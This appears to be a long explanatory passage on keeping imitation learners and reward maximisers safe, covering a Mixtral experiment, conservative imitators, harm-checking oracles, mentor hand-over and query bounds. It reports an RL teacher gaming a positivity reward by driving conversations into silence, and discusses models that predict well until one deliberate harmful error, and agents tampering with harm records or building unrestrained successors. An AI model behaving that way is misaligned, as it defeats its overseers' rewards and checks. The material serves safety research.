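The same paper tests part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model released in 2023. Mixtral plays a student in a conversation, and a program trained by reinforcement learning plays the teacher. After each of the student's replies, another model rates how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and this rating is the teacher's reward. The teacher's base policy is also Mixtral. Each conversation ends after 256 tokens (word fragments).

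The researchers first tried a standard penalty for each token, but couldn't tune it. Once the program found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the program from learning at all. They therefore built a network that can't exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

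The teachers with 20 nats learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which count as neutral and earn 0.5 each. These teachers also switched from double to single spacing, which fits more replies into the conversation. They used most of their 20 nats early, to start the pattern. Continuing it took very few, because Mixtral predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. The teachers with 10 nats had too few to change the spacing, and they achieved silence less consistently.

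GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and judged which was better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mixtral against a 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Untrained Mixtral against a 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against a 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

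With a budget of 10 nats, the program can make a behaviour certain only if the base predictor gives it a probability of at least e^−10, or about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the program stayed within 10 nats of the predictor but moved more than 10 nats from the people the predictor imitates.

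They also doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat teachers and rose for the 20-nat teachers. The total budget therefore matters more than the average per token, since a switch uses up budget only once and its benefit lasts until the end of the conversation.

The experiment supports the claim that a reward-seeking program can push a predictor into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, because silence happens to be both simple and well rewarded here, and the study uses one base model and one crude reward.

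### The conservative imitator as a restraint

The paper proposes replacing the predictor with the conservative imitator. As long as the true model is in the top set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. A program's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the human, so any KL limit is at least as strict as it would be with the human as the base. If the human would never send the file, a program that stays within the limit won't either. For events that the human causes one time in a billion, the ceilings in the table's middle column still apply, so a limit of 10 nats would be far too loose.

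The altered programs from the proof lose their influence under this rule, because one credible model that rules out an action is enough to block it. But the imitator's probabilities may then add up to much less than 1. In the worst case they are all zero, and every policy that acts has an infinite divergence from the imitator. The reward-seeking program must therefore be able to refuse to act, and ideally it then asks the human. Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because the conservative imitator is intractable.

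In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replies that if we can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. A third comment argues that rewards extrapolate further than normal behaviour does, since one could sensibly reward a program for winning at chess or curing malaria even if no person would think of its intermediate steps.

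This objection is valid, because a limit that blocks what the human would never do also blocks good ideas the human would never have. The paper accepts this and expects performance somewhat better than human, not the best possible. The program can still combine actions people might take and choose the more successful ones, but every unusual step uses up some of its budget.

The discussion also compares the silent teacher with adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause a classifier to give a wrong answer. In both cases, an optimiser exploits a flawed model while staying close to normal data. The commenter suggests checking that the output looks normal at several scales, for example in a summary as well as word by word. A silent conversation would fail this check. The commenter adds that a KL limit relative to the real human should do this automatically, but nobody has the human's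 exact probabilities.

### Estimating harm directly

A designer can also check each action for harm without changing the program's policy. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes blocking an action if any theory in the top set gives it a probability of harm above a threshold. Actions don't have to resemble anything a human would do. But the theories must describe the world and what counts as harm, whereas the imitator only needs models of the human.

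The paper tests this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a single payout is too high, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features raise an arm's average payout. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all have the same prior weight. A game lasts up to 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

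When α was close to 1, the check rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. When α was close to 0, the check blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as a check that uses the average probability of harm over all theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The guarantee requires α to be below 1/1,024 in this game, so it covers only very cautious settings.

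Even a check that knew the true theory failed when the threshold was too high. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 rounds is 93%. A limit on each action's risk lets the program take that much risk at every step, and the risk can add up. To keep the risk of disaster below 1% over 1,000 steps, a fixed threshold would have to be about one in 100,000.

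A program might also try to prevent harm from being recorded. As long as the records are correct, no data can distinguish the theory "harm has occurred" from the theory "the records show harm". With a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay in the top set, and the check uses whichever gives the higher risk. If tampering with the records is harmful under the theory about real harm, the check can block the first attempt.

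### Making new events look dangerous

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses uncertainty about unprecedented events to restrain a reward maximiser. The agent considers all computable environments. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. The agent maximises expected reward most of the time, but hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. It also hands over control at random, less and less often, to learn what the mentors can achieve.

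The argument resembles the proof about altered programs. For every model of the environment, another is identical until E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. No data from before E can distinguish the two. If the agent assigns these altered models a total probability of q, the expected value after E is at most 1 − (L + 1)q, which is −1 or less once q reaches 2/(L + 1). The agent would then have to hand over control, so it avoids causing E itself.

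Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, the reward-maximising part of the agent never causes E before a mentor does. If L is a thousand times that minimum, mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences of E. The reward-maximising part therefore never causes a catastrophe with a short description if the mentors never do. Unlike Theorem 5, this result does not depend on the length of the run.

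The required L doubles with each additional bit in the description of E. If K(E) + C is 40, L must be about a trillion. The expected number of steps at which the agent hands over for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. With γ at 0.99 and w at 1/1,000, that limit is about 760 trillion steps. The agent may hand over at far fewer steps, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

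The agent also avoids causing unprecedented events that would be beneficial, because it cannot tell a new cure from a new disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can show they are safe. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

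## How many questions the human must answer

If the human never acts at random, a forecaster can follow the weighted majority of its models and make at most log₂(1/w(true)) mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. An imitator can't safely follow the majority if one wrong reply could ruin the lawyer's practice. It has to ask the human whenever a credible model disagrees with the others, and the answer may eliminate only that model.

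### One model against the rest

In the 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an example of how large the difference can be. In his example, the human never acts at random, and the learner has N equally weighted models, one of which is true. The learner faces N decisions, each of which could end in catastrophe. On one critical decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the other decisions, a different wrong model disagrees with the rest, which are all correct.

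With 1,000 models, the learner can't tell at the start which decision is the critical one, because on every decision one model's prediction differs from the other 999. The lone model is wrong on 999 of the decisions, but on the critical one it is the true model. If the learner followed the majority on half of the decisions, it would have an even chance of causing the catastrophe.

Michael Cohen, who wrote the post, replied that the decisions are not quite symmetrical, because earlier answers eliminate some models, but he accepted the conclusion. The learner can stop asking once the human has answered the critical query, since that answer eliminates every wrong model. The learner makes 999 queries in the worst case, and about 500 on average if the critical decision is equally likely to come at any point. A forecaster that follows the majority makes at most one wrong guess, but that guess would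 almost always cause the catastrophe.

The number of queries is therefore proportional to 1/w(true). Christiano thinks the true model of a real human probably has a prior weight below 2^(−10^14). At that weight, the number of queries would have about 30 trillion digits.

The bound proved in Theorem 1 is even worse. It grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w(true), because α must be smaller than w(true). The table omits constant factors.

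| Bits needed to describe the true model | Mixture's total error, at most | Queries in Christiano's example | Fourth power of 1/w(true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 1 million | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 69 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2.6 × 10^120 |

Cohen and colleagues call the fourth power a weakness of their approach.

An older result suggests that a cost proportional to the number of models is unavoidable in the worst case, but that the fourth power may not be. Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, imagine a newcomer to a town with k weather forecasters, one of whom always gives the true probability of rain. Each day, the newcomer must either state a probability within a set tolerance of the truth or say "I don't know" and then see whether it rains. Diuk and colleagues prove that the number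 of "I don't know" answers needed in the worst case is of the order of

k / tolerance² × ln(k / permitted chance of failure)

With 1,000 forecasters, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound on the number of questions is about 990,000, ignoring constant factors. In the worst case, the newcomer has to eliminate the false forecasters one at a time, and eliminating each one takes many days of weather data.

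Their algorithm achieves this rate. It outputs "I don't know" when the remaining forecasters differ by more than the tolerance, and it drops any forecaster whose squared errors are clearly larger than another's. But its guarantee is weaker than the conservative imitator's. With a tolerance of 0.1, it could give a probability of almost 0.1 to something the human would never do.

### Kosoy's rule

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, responded to Christiano's example with a rule that needs far fewer queries if harmful models are rare. A harmful model here is one that predicts well until it makes one deliberate error.

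The rule, which *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* records in the comments, is for a human who never acts at random and chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The designer must know two numbers. The true model's prior weight is at least δ (delta), and the harmful models' prior weights add up to at most ε, which in this rule has nothing to do with accuracy. The learner then proceeds as follows:

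1. Before the first step, it discards every model with a prior weight below δ.
2. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining models that predict 0, and does the same for those that predict 1. Call the totals p₀ and p₁.
3. It chooses 0 if p₀ is greater than p₁ + ε or if p₁ is zero. It chooses 1 if p₁ is greater than p₀ + ε or if p₀ is zero.
4. Otherwise it queries the human and discards every model that predicted the wrong action.

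Suppose ε is 0.02, p₀ is 0.30 and p₁ is 0.25. Even if all the harmful models predict 0, the harmless models that predict 0 have a weight of at least 0.28, which is still more than 0.25. The harmless models alone would therefore also have chosen 0, and Kosoy assumes that their choice is safe. If p₀ were only 0.26, the harmful models might have changed the outcome, so the learner would query.

To bound the number of queries, let p be the total weight of the remaining models before a query. The learner queries only if p₀ and p₁ differ by at most ε, so the models that survive the answer have a total weight of at most (p + ε)/2. Each query removes nearly half of the weight as long as p is much larger than ε. After about log₂(1/ε) queries, less than 2ε remains.

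From then on, a query may eliminate only one model. But each model has a weight of at least δ, so there are at most 2ε/δ left. Altogether:

number of queries ≤ about log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ

This agrees with Kosoy's estimate, which is on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If δ is one in a million and the harmful models together weigh one in a thousand, the limit is about 2,010 queries. If they together weigh one in a million, the limit is about 22. In either case, a learner that queried at every disagreement might need almost a million queries.

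The rule saves queries by allowing harmless mistakes. It may choose an action that the human would not have chosen, as long as the harmless models would have outvoted the true one. In Christiano's example, all the wrong models are harmful, so ε is nearly 1 and the rule saves no queries.

Kosoy considers it plausible that the harmless models' choices are safe but would like a formal justification. One commenter objects that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless model. For example, one model of the lawyer might promise a client an answer by Friday, and another might then take Friday off. The rule also assumes that a query never makes matters worse. Christiano asks whether many such systems might stop and wait for humans at the same time.

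Christiano agrees that the rule settles how many queries are needed for humans who never act at random. For those who do, he expects the number to be on the order of (ε/δ)², because a harmful model could shift its probabilities slightly instead of making one obvious error. He gives no proof, but small shifts do take many answers to detect. Distinguishing a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.51, for example, takes on the order of 10,000.

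### How much weight the harmful models have

The number of queries the human must answer under Kosoy's rule depends mainly on ε/δ, the weight of the harmful models relative to that of the true one. If each extra bit of length halves a model's prior weight, this ratio doubles for each bit by which the harmful models are shorter than the true one. The table shows how long a lawyer who answers 100 queries a day would need, again leaving out constant factors.

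| How much shorter the harmful models are | ε/δ | Time for ε/δ queries | Time for (ε/δ)² queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 32 | Less than a day | 10 days |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 10 days | 29 years |
| 20 bits | 1 million | 29 years | 30 million years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 3.5 × 10^25 years | 4.4 × 10^55 years |

Cohen expects the ratio to be manageable, and argues first that most wrong models fail early. If the learner's first observation is a paragraph of text, Cohen expects at least half of the models that started with more weight than the true one to have predicted something else. As long as this continues, the number of queries grows only logarithmically. Eventually the only wrong models left with substantial weight may be those that could predict correctly but err on purpose. The number of queries then depends on their weight relative to the true model's, rather than on the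 true model's tiny prior weight.

Cohen's second argument is that the true model should be shorter than a harmful one. A harmful model must compute both what the human would do and when to deviate from it, so it contains the true model as a part.

Christiano replies that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A harmful model might be a short program that simulates a world in which intelligent agents arise and work out the human's policy. If models are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the true model needed 100 more bits than a harmful one. This difference is one ten-billionth of the model's length, but it would make the bound useless, as the last row of the table shows.

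Cohen points out that one query is enough to stop a single harmful model, however much weight it has. Christiano answers that if one harmful model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there must be about 2^100 harmful models no longer than the true one, since anyone can pad the short one with up to 100 meaningless bits.

They also disagree about when harmful models would err. Cohen argues that some moments offer much more influence than others, so many harmful models would choose the same one, and a single query would eliminate them all. He adds that the models could tire the human with queries by spreading out their errors, but no individual model would gain from doing so. Christiano doubts that a competent model would choose a moment when a query is almost certain. He argues that if the human will answer a billion queries and there are a billion such models, the damage will be at least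 as bad as the billionth-best opportunity allows.

Cohen responds that if α is low enough, a harmful model's error itself triggers a query, whenever it occurs. He also cares about the share of steps at which the human must answer, not the total number. By that standard, an endless series of queries is acceptable if they are rare enough.

Kosoy suggests changing the prior so that harmful models lose any advantage from being shorter. Some of a model's bits may be used to pick out the learner's data from a simulated world, and a harmful model might use fewer bits for this. Her prior would give every model a large allowance for this step. Christiano worries that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in such a prior.

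Cohen's argument about early failures is convincing for ordinary wrong models, but it doesn't apply to models that agree with the human until a chosen moment. For those, the bound depends on the difference in length. The table suggests that the bound is useful in practice only if the harmful models are at most about ten bits shorter, or about five if the human acts at random. Nobody can compare the lengths of such programs that precisely. Christiano wants a formal version of the argument about early failures, because any useful theorem would rest on it. Cohen agrees, but suspects that a formal version might only restate the argument in symbols and assume it's true.

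### Letting the human go first

Cohen and colleagues make a related informal argument about pre-training. The human makes the first decisions alone, and the resulting weights then serve as the new prior weights. If half of the models confidently predict the wrong action, one decision nearly doubles the true model's weight, and ten such decisions raise it about a thousandfold. If the designer raises α by the same factor, the limit in Theorem 1 falls by a factor of about 10^12.

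The paper also describes the worst case, in which each false model errs at a different decision. With 1,000 equally weighted models, pre-training on 100 decisions raises the true model's weight only from 1/1,000 to 1/900. Pre-training therefore does very little against models that are wrong only once, though it works well against models that are often wrong.

### Allowing a few mistakes

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh) introduced the framework in which a learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know". With a finite class of deterministic models, the learner can say "I don't know" whenever the remaining models make different predictions. The true answer then eliminates at least one model, so a learner with a million models needs at most 999,999 true answers.

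Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, show that this number falls sharply if the learner may make a few mistakes. With m permitted mistakes and N models, their limit is (m + 1) × N^(1/(m+1)). For a million models:

| Mistakes permitted | "I don't know" answers, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

A learner that is allowed one mistake says "I don't know" only if at least 1,000 models support the minority answer. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least 1,000 models, so the learner can say it at most 1,000 times before the first mistake. If the learner makes a mistake, the minority was right, and fewer than 1,000 models remain. The learner can then say "I don't know" whenever the remaining models disagree.

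The method assumes that the learner receives the correct answer after every prediction, but an imitator that sends a wrong reply without querying the human may never receive it. The method also assumes that the permitted mistake is tolerable. In Christiano's example, permitting one mistake would eliminate almost all the queries, but that mistake would be catastrophic.

A simple structure may not help a learner that must never make a mistake. Suppose the lawyer declines every invitation that has at least one feature on some list, and the learner knows only that the list is drawn from 100 possible features. There are 2^100 possible rules, but a forecaster can learn the right one with at most 100 mistakes. A learner that makes no mistakes may have to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows exponentially with the number of features. Sayedi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for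 such rules that makes at most 50 mistakes in this example. If it makes M mistakes, it says "I don't know" at most 100 − 2M times.

### Classes with fewer surprises

Some classes can't contain a long series of models that each disagree only once. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues measure this with the eluder dimension in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*. It is the length of the longest series of situations where, in each one, some model differs from the truth after closely matching it in all the earlier ones. In Christiano's example with 1,000 models, it is 999, the maximum for a class of that size. But if the lawyer's probability of accepting is a weighted sum of ten features of the message, the eluder dimension is only about ten, even though the class is infinite.

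Their limit on the number of queries, without constants and slowly growing factors, is

eluder dimension × regression error / margin²

The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the expert's two most likely actions. The regression error is the extra loss of a routine that keeps refitting the model to the answers so far, compared with the best model in hindsight. Suppose the lawyer accepts every kind of invitation either at least 70% or at most 30% of the time, so the margin is at least 0.4. For ten features and a million messages, the formula gives about 8,600 queries. Messages with a smaller margin would add at most one query each. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a learner that makes as few wrong choices as theirs cannot avoid a query count of this kind.

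The result assumes that the class contains the true model, and it allows the learner to make some wrong choices. The learner also always picks the action to which it assigns the highest probability, so it wouldn't imitate the lawyer in the sense used so far.

Plaut and colleagues consider irreparable mistakes. They assume local generalization, meaning that the human's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. In Christiano's example the decisions are unrelated, so an answer about one provides no information about the safety of the next.

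Even with local generalization, a learner whose share of queries falls to zero is provably almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the human never would. The class must also be easy enough for a forecaster, as it is when an adversary can force no more than a fixed number of mistakes on the best forecaster. When both conditions hold, the share of queries and the total extra risk of catastrophe tend to zero as the planned run gets longer.

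The learner needs no prior weights or restarts, but the human's policy must be deterministic, belong to a known class and depend only on the current input. Local generalization can also fail if similarity is judged naively, because two email addresses that differ by one letter may belong to a client and the client's opponent. But the theorem requires only that some description of the messages satisfies the condition, and the learner doesn't have to know which one.

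### Query rates and restarts

A designer can also choose a query rate directly. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) describes a learner that queries the expert about situations far from those already labelled. The designer sets the distance threshold so that a chosen share of the situations in a trial run, say 5%, lies beyond it. On simulated robots, the learner made up to 96% fewer queries than DAgger, which asks about every situation, and earned at least as much reward as the expert.

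The chosen rate is not guaranteed. The formal result treats the trial situations and the later ones as interchangeable, but the learner's policy changes during training and each situation depends on the one before. Firouzkouhi and colleagues therefore call the result an idealised reference. Their learner also asks questions only after an episode ends, so its questions cannot prevent mistakes in that episode.

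With restarts, the number of queries can grow with only the logarithm of the size of the class. For the method of Viano and colleagues, which matches the expert's reward but not necessarily the expert's behaviour, it is of the order of

H³ × (Q/ε)² × ln(size of the class)

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, Q is the largest possible value of the learner's estimates of future reward, and ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. For an infinite class, the size is the number of functions needed to approximate all the others. If H is 100 and ε is a tenth of Q, the factor in front of the logarithm is 100 million.

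The method in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) also needs only a logarithmic number of questions, and it doesn't assume that the class contains the expert's policy. But it does require restarts, an expert who can recover from the learner's mistakes, a routine that finds the policy with the fewest errors on any given dataset, and sample situations from a source that covers everything the candidate policies might encounter.

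Their bound on the learner's extra cost has the same main term as DAgger's, no matter how many questions the expert answers. That term stays above zero as long as the best policy in the class sometimes disagrees with the expert.

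## When no model in the class matches the human

The lifetime bounds for the Bayesian mixture and the conservative imitator assume that the class contains the human's exact policy (realizability). Cohen and colleagues call this one of the main weaknesses of their results. They expect any computational model of a person to differ somewhat from the person, and their theorems don't cover a class that contains only a close approximation.

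### Can a class contain a person?

Realizability requires the lawyer's replies to have definite probabilities given the recorded history. Some program in the class must compute those probabilities, and the learner must be able to run that program.

Cohen defends the assumption in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that some model in the class matches the human. A program that models the whole world has to model the computer it runs on, so it would have to contain itself. An imitator only has to model a person, and it can be bigger than that person. Cohen adds that even a model of the whole world could leave out the computer. As long as the computer stays isolated from the world outside it, a model of that outside world makes the same predictions as a complete one.

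A large enough model class could contain the true model of the human, but the class a real imitator uses may be too small. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the class to programs that run in linear time, which makes the imitator computable. But nobody knows whether such a program could reproduce a lawyer's judgment exactly.

The demonstrator can also become more complex. In one use of imitation, a human works with many copies of an imitator, a new imitator learns to copy the whole team, and the process repeats. A commenter points out that after enough rounds the team is too complex to simulate exactly, even if the original human was not. Similarly, an imitator of a lawyer who drafts replies with a large AI model has to model both the lawyer and the AI.

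Hidden information causes a different problem. Suppose the lawyer accepts 90% of invitations in periods when a partner has phoned to ask for new business, and 50% otherwise. The assistant sees only the inbox. If each invitation has an even chance of following such a call, independently of the others, a very simple model that always forecasts 70% is exactly right. But if each period lasts for weeks, the right forecast depends on the lawyer's recent replies, because a run of acceptances suggests that the partner has phoned. The true policy, as a function of the inbox, then includes a model of the partner. In general, it may include models of everyone who influences the lawyer outside the inbox, so the imitator has to be bigger than all of them together.

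### What the mixture still guarantees

The mixture keeps a weaker guarantee. On every sequence, its total log loss is at most ln(1/w(ν)) above that of any model ν (nu) in the class, even if ν is wrong. Subtracting the true policy's log loss from both totals and averaging over the sequences that the lawyer would produce gives

total KL divergence of the mixture ≤ total KL divergence of ν + ln(1/w(ν))

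This bound holds for every model in the class, so the lowest of these bounds applies to the mixture. If ν is the true model, its divergence is zero and the bound reduces to the original one. Otherwise the first term usually keeps growing.

For example, suppose the nearest model loses 0.001 nats per step and has a prior weight of 1/1,000. After a million steps, its divergence is 1,000 nats, and the limit on the mixture's divergence is 1,006.9 nats instead of 6.9. The expected number of forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 can reach about 100,700, compared with 690 if the model were exactly right. Each further million steps adds 100,000 to that limit, so the bound now restricts the rate of error rather than the lifetime total.

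A model that loses an average of only 0.001 nats per step can be very good, or it can occasionally be badly wrong, and the bound doesn't distinguish between these cases. If the lawyer accepts 70% of invitations, a model that always forecasts 72% loses about that much, and each forecast is off by only 0.02. A second model with the same average loss could be much more dangerous. It could be exactly right on 999 messages in every 1,000 and, on the other one, give a probability of only 37% to a reply that the lawyer is certain to send.

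A larger class can reduce the loss per step. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits loses 0.001 nats per step, and a program of 100,000 bits loses 0.0001. The table gives the upper bound, in nats, that each program places on the mixture's total loss, assuming each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight.

| Steps | Limit from the short program | Limit from the long program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,693 | 69,415 |
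| 100 million | 100,693 | 79,315 |
| 1 billion | 1,000,693 | 169,315 |

The short program gives the better bound for the first 76 million steps, and the long one after that. The designer doesn't have to decide when to switch. If no program is exactly right but the class contains programs whose average loss is as close to zero as we like, the mixture's average divergence per step tends to zero, though its total divergence may still grow indefinitely.

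### The nearest model may not behave best

In this bound, the nearest model is the one with the lowest log loss. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that this model can behave much worse than another model in the class. Next-token prediction, the usual way to train a language model, trains it to predict each word fragment from the ones before it by minimising the sum of the log losses. Behaviour cloning with log loss does the same for actions.

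The paper considers learners that see many independent episodes, each H steps long. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over complete episodes. This distance is the sum, over all possible episodes, of the squared difference between the square roots of the episode's two probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no episode in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when a model assigns zero probability to something the expert does.

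The approximation factor, C, is the number in the following guarantee:

learner's squared distance ≤ C × best model's squared distance + a term that shrinks with more data

If the class contains the expert's policy, the best model's distance is zero and C doesn't matter, so cloning can avoid any dependence on episode length. If it doesn't, a factor that grows with H makes the learner worse relative to the best model available as episodes get longer.

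An example from the paper, adapted to the lawyer's threads, has two models, F and G. One thread in 1,000 is about fraud. Model F is exactly right except in fraud threads, where it gives each of the lawyer's replies a probability of 10%. Model G is exactly right except in threads about fees, where it gets the first reply wrong with probability 20%. The share of threads about fees is set to grow with thread length, and is 23% when each thread has 100 replies.

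F behaves far better, since it goes wrong only in fraud threads, which are one in 1,000. G goes wrong in a fifth of the fee threads, or 4.6% of all threads. But F's expected log loss is 0.23 nats per thread and G's is 0.05, so training on log loss selects G. Log loss penalises F for all 100 replies in a fraud thread, even though the thread no longer matches the lawyer's after the first wrong reply and further mistakes make little difference.

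| Replies per thread | Threads where F goes wrong | Threads where G goes wrong | G's squared distance divided by F's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.46% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 4.6% | 24 |
| 400 | 0.1% | 18% | 97 |

More data doesn't help, because it only makes the choice of G more certain. A Bayesian mixture has the same problem, since its weights also depend on log loss. If F and G start with equal weights, the odds after 1,000 threads of 100 replies are typically about 10^78 to 1 in favour of G. If F gave the lawyer's replies in fraud threads a probability of zero, a single fraud thread would eliminate it, so log loss has no finite approximation factor in the worst case.

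Rohatgi and colleagues also prove an upper limit. Let W be the largest ratio between the expert's probability for an action and a model's, which is 10 in the example, and let δ be the permitted chance of failure. Up to a constant, the factor for log loss is at most H × ln W / δ. Two changes to the method improve this limit, though neither removes H. A designer can remove δ by fitting a model to each of several parts of the data and then choosing among the fitted models with a more robust test. Mixing the expert's own probabilities into each model during training replaces ln W with a slowly growing logarithm. The second change is possible when a small AI model copies a large one, but not when the expert is a lawyer who can't state her probabilities.

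### A better method that is too slow

With unlimited computation, a learner can achieve a constant factor, whatever the length of the episodes. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for the ρ-estimator (rho-estimator), a method that Baraud and Birgé developed in statistics. It compares models in pairs on complete episodes. If r is F's probability for a thread divided by G's, F receives a penalty of

(1 − √r) / (1 + √r)

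This score lies between −1 and 1, so F can't lose more than one point on a thread, however long it is. In a fraud thread, r is almost zero and F loses nearly one point. In a fee thread, r is 1/0.8 = 1.25 and F gains 0.056 points. Over 1,000 threads of 100 replies, F loses about 1 point on fraud and gains about 13 on fees, so the method selects F. With more than two models, it selects the one whose lowest total score against any other model is highest.

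The constant in the proof is 68, so if the best model's squared distance is 0.001, the guarantee is 0.068 plus the term that shrinks with more data. The main obstacle is computation, because a class of a million models has about a trillion ordered pairs, and a class of neural networks has far too many members to list.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no choice of loss for each step can reduce the factor below the order of H for every class. Their proof covers any learner that settles its rule for each step before seeing how the expert acts at later steps. The result holds even with unlimited data, and also applies to the older interactive method that trains a separate policy for each step.

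In their example, the expert always produces the same string of H bits. For each step, the learner must choose a rule based on a guess at the whole string. If the guess is right up to that step, the rule works in all but one of 2^H starting situations, and each guess has a different situation where it fails. A learner that knew the string could use the same guess throughout and fail in only one situation, but a learner that proceeds step by step must keep changing its guess as it discovers new bits, and each new guess adds a situation where it fails. This second learner's expected error is at least H/8 times the lowest possible.

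This is weak evidence of practical harm. With 100 steps, the learner's guaranteed disadvantage is about 12 bad situations out of 10^30 instead of one. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the best model's error is exponentially small in this example and leave finding a stronger example as an open question. The example with F and G has much larger errors, but it concerns only log loss.

### Why a fast algorithm probably can't do much better

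A completely different algorithm might still be both fast and accurate. Rohatgi and colleagues examine this possibility for autoregressive linear models. Such a model scores each possible next action with a weighted sum of fixed features of the history, and gives the action a probability proportional to e^score. The last layer of a language model works the same way, except that the features are also learned. If the class contains the expert's policy, training these models on log loss is both fast and accurate.

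If it does not, the paper proves a limit for all algorithms that run in polynomial time. Let m be the larger of H and the number of features. For any fixed c above zero, no such algorithm can guarantee a factor of

e^((ln m)^(1−c))

This rules out constant factors and factors proportional to ln m. It leaves open a factor such as √H, which would still be much better than H.

The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. Each example consists of n random bits and a label that shows whether a hidden subset of the positions, the same for every example, contains an odd or even number of ones. Noise flips a fixed share of the labels, say a quarter. An algorithm must distinguish these examples from ones with purely random labels. The assumption is that any algorithm needs time 2^(n^(1−o(1))) to do this, where the exponent grows almost as fast as n.

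Rohatgi and colleagues turn each noisy label into an episode of H actions, each only weakly correlated with the hidden answer. If each of 10,000 actions is right 50.5% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. At each step, a linear model only has to predict nearly even odds. The class contains a model that does this correctly for all but a few unusual inputs, so the best model's error is small. Any learner that came close enough to this model could recover the hidden answer by majority vote, and a fast learner that did so would contradict the assumption.

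The assumption still stood in September 2026. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) calls the difficulty of this problem a common assumption in cryptography and cites a 2003 algorithm that runs in 2^(O(n/log n)) time. For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is about 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1000 for trying every subset. A later variant needs far fewer examples but more time. Both running times are compatible with the assumption.

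Nobody has proved the assumption, however, and the theoretical support for it is limited. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) describes a proof that links the problem to the hardest cases of a decoding problem, but only when the labels are almost pure noise. Yu and Zhang extended this link to subexponential algorithms in 2021. According to *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026), such results don't rule out a much faster algorithm when the noise level is constant, as it is here. The main evidence for the assumption is that researchers have worked on the problem for decades without finding such an algorithm.

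More computing time can improve accuracy somewhat. When there are only two possible actions, Rohatgi and colleagues divide each episode into blocks of K steps and apply a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator to each block. This lowers the factor from the order of H to the order of H/K. The running time is polynomial for any fixed K, but it rises very steeply with K. If K is the cube root of H, the factor is H^(2/3) and the running time is roughly e^(H^(2/3)). For episodes of 1,000 steps, the factor is then 100 instead of 1,000, but the computation takes about 10^43 operations, ignoring constants and logarithms.

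| Method | Approximation factor, without constants | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | H × ln W / δ | Fast for linear models |
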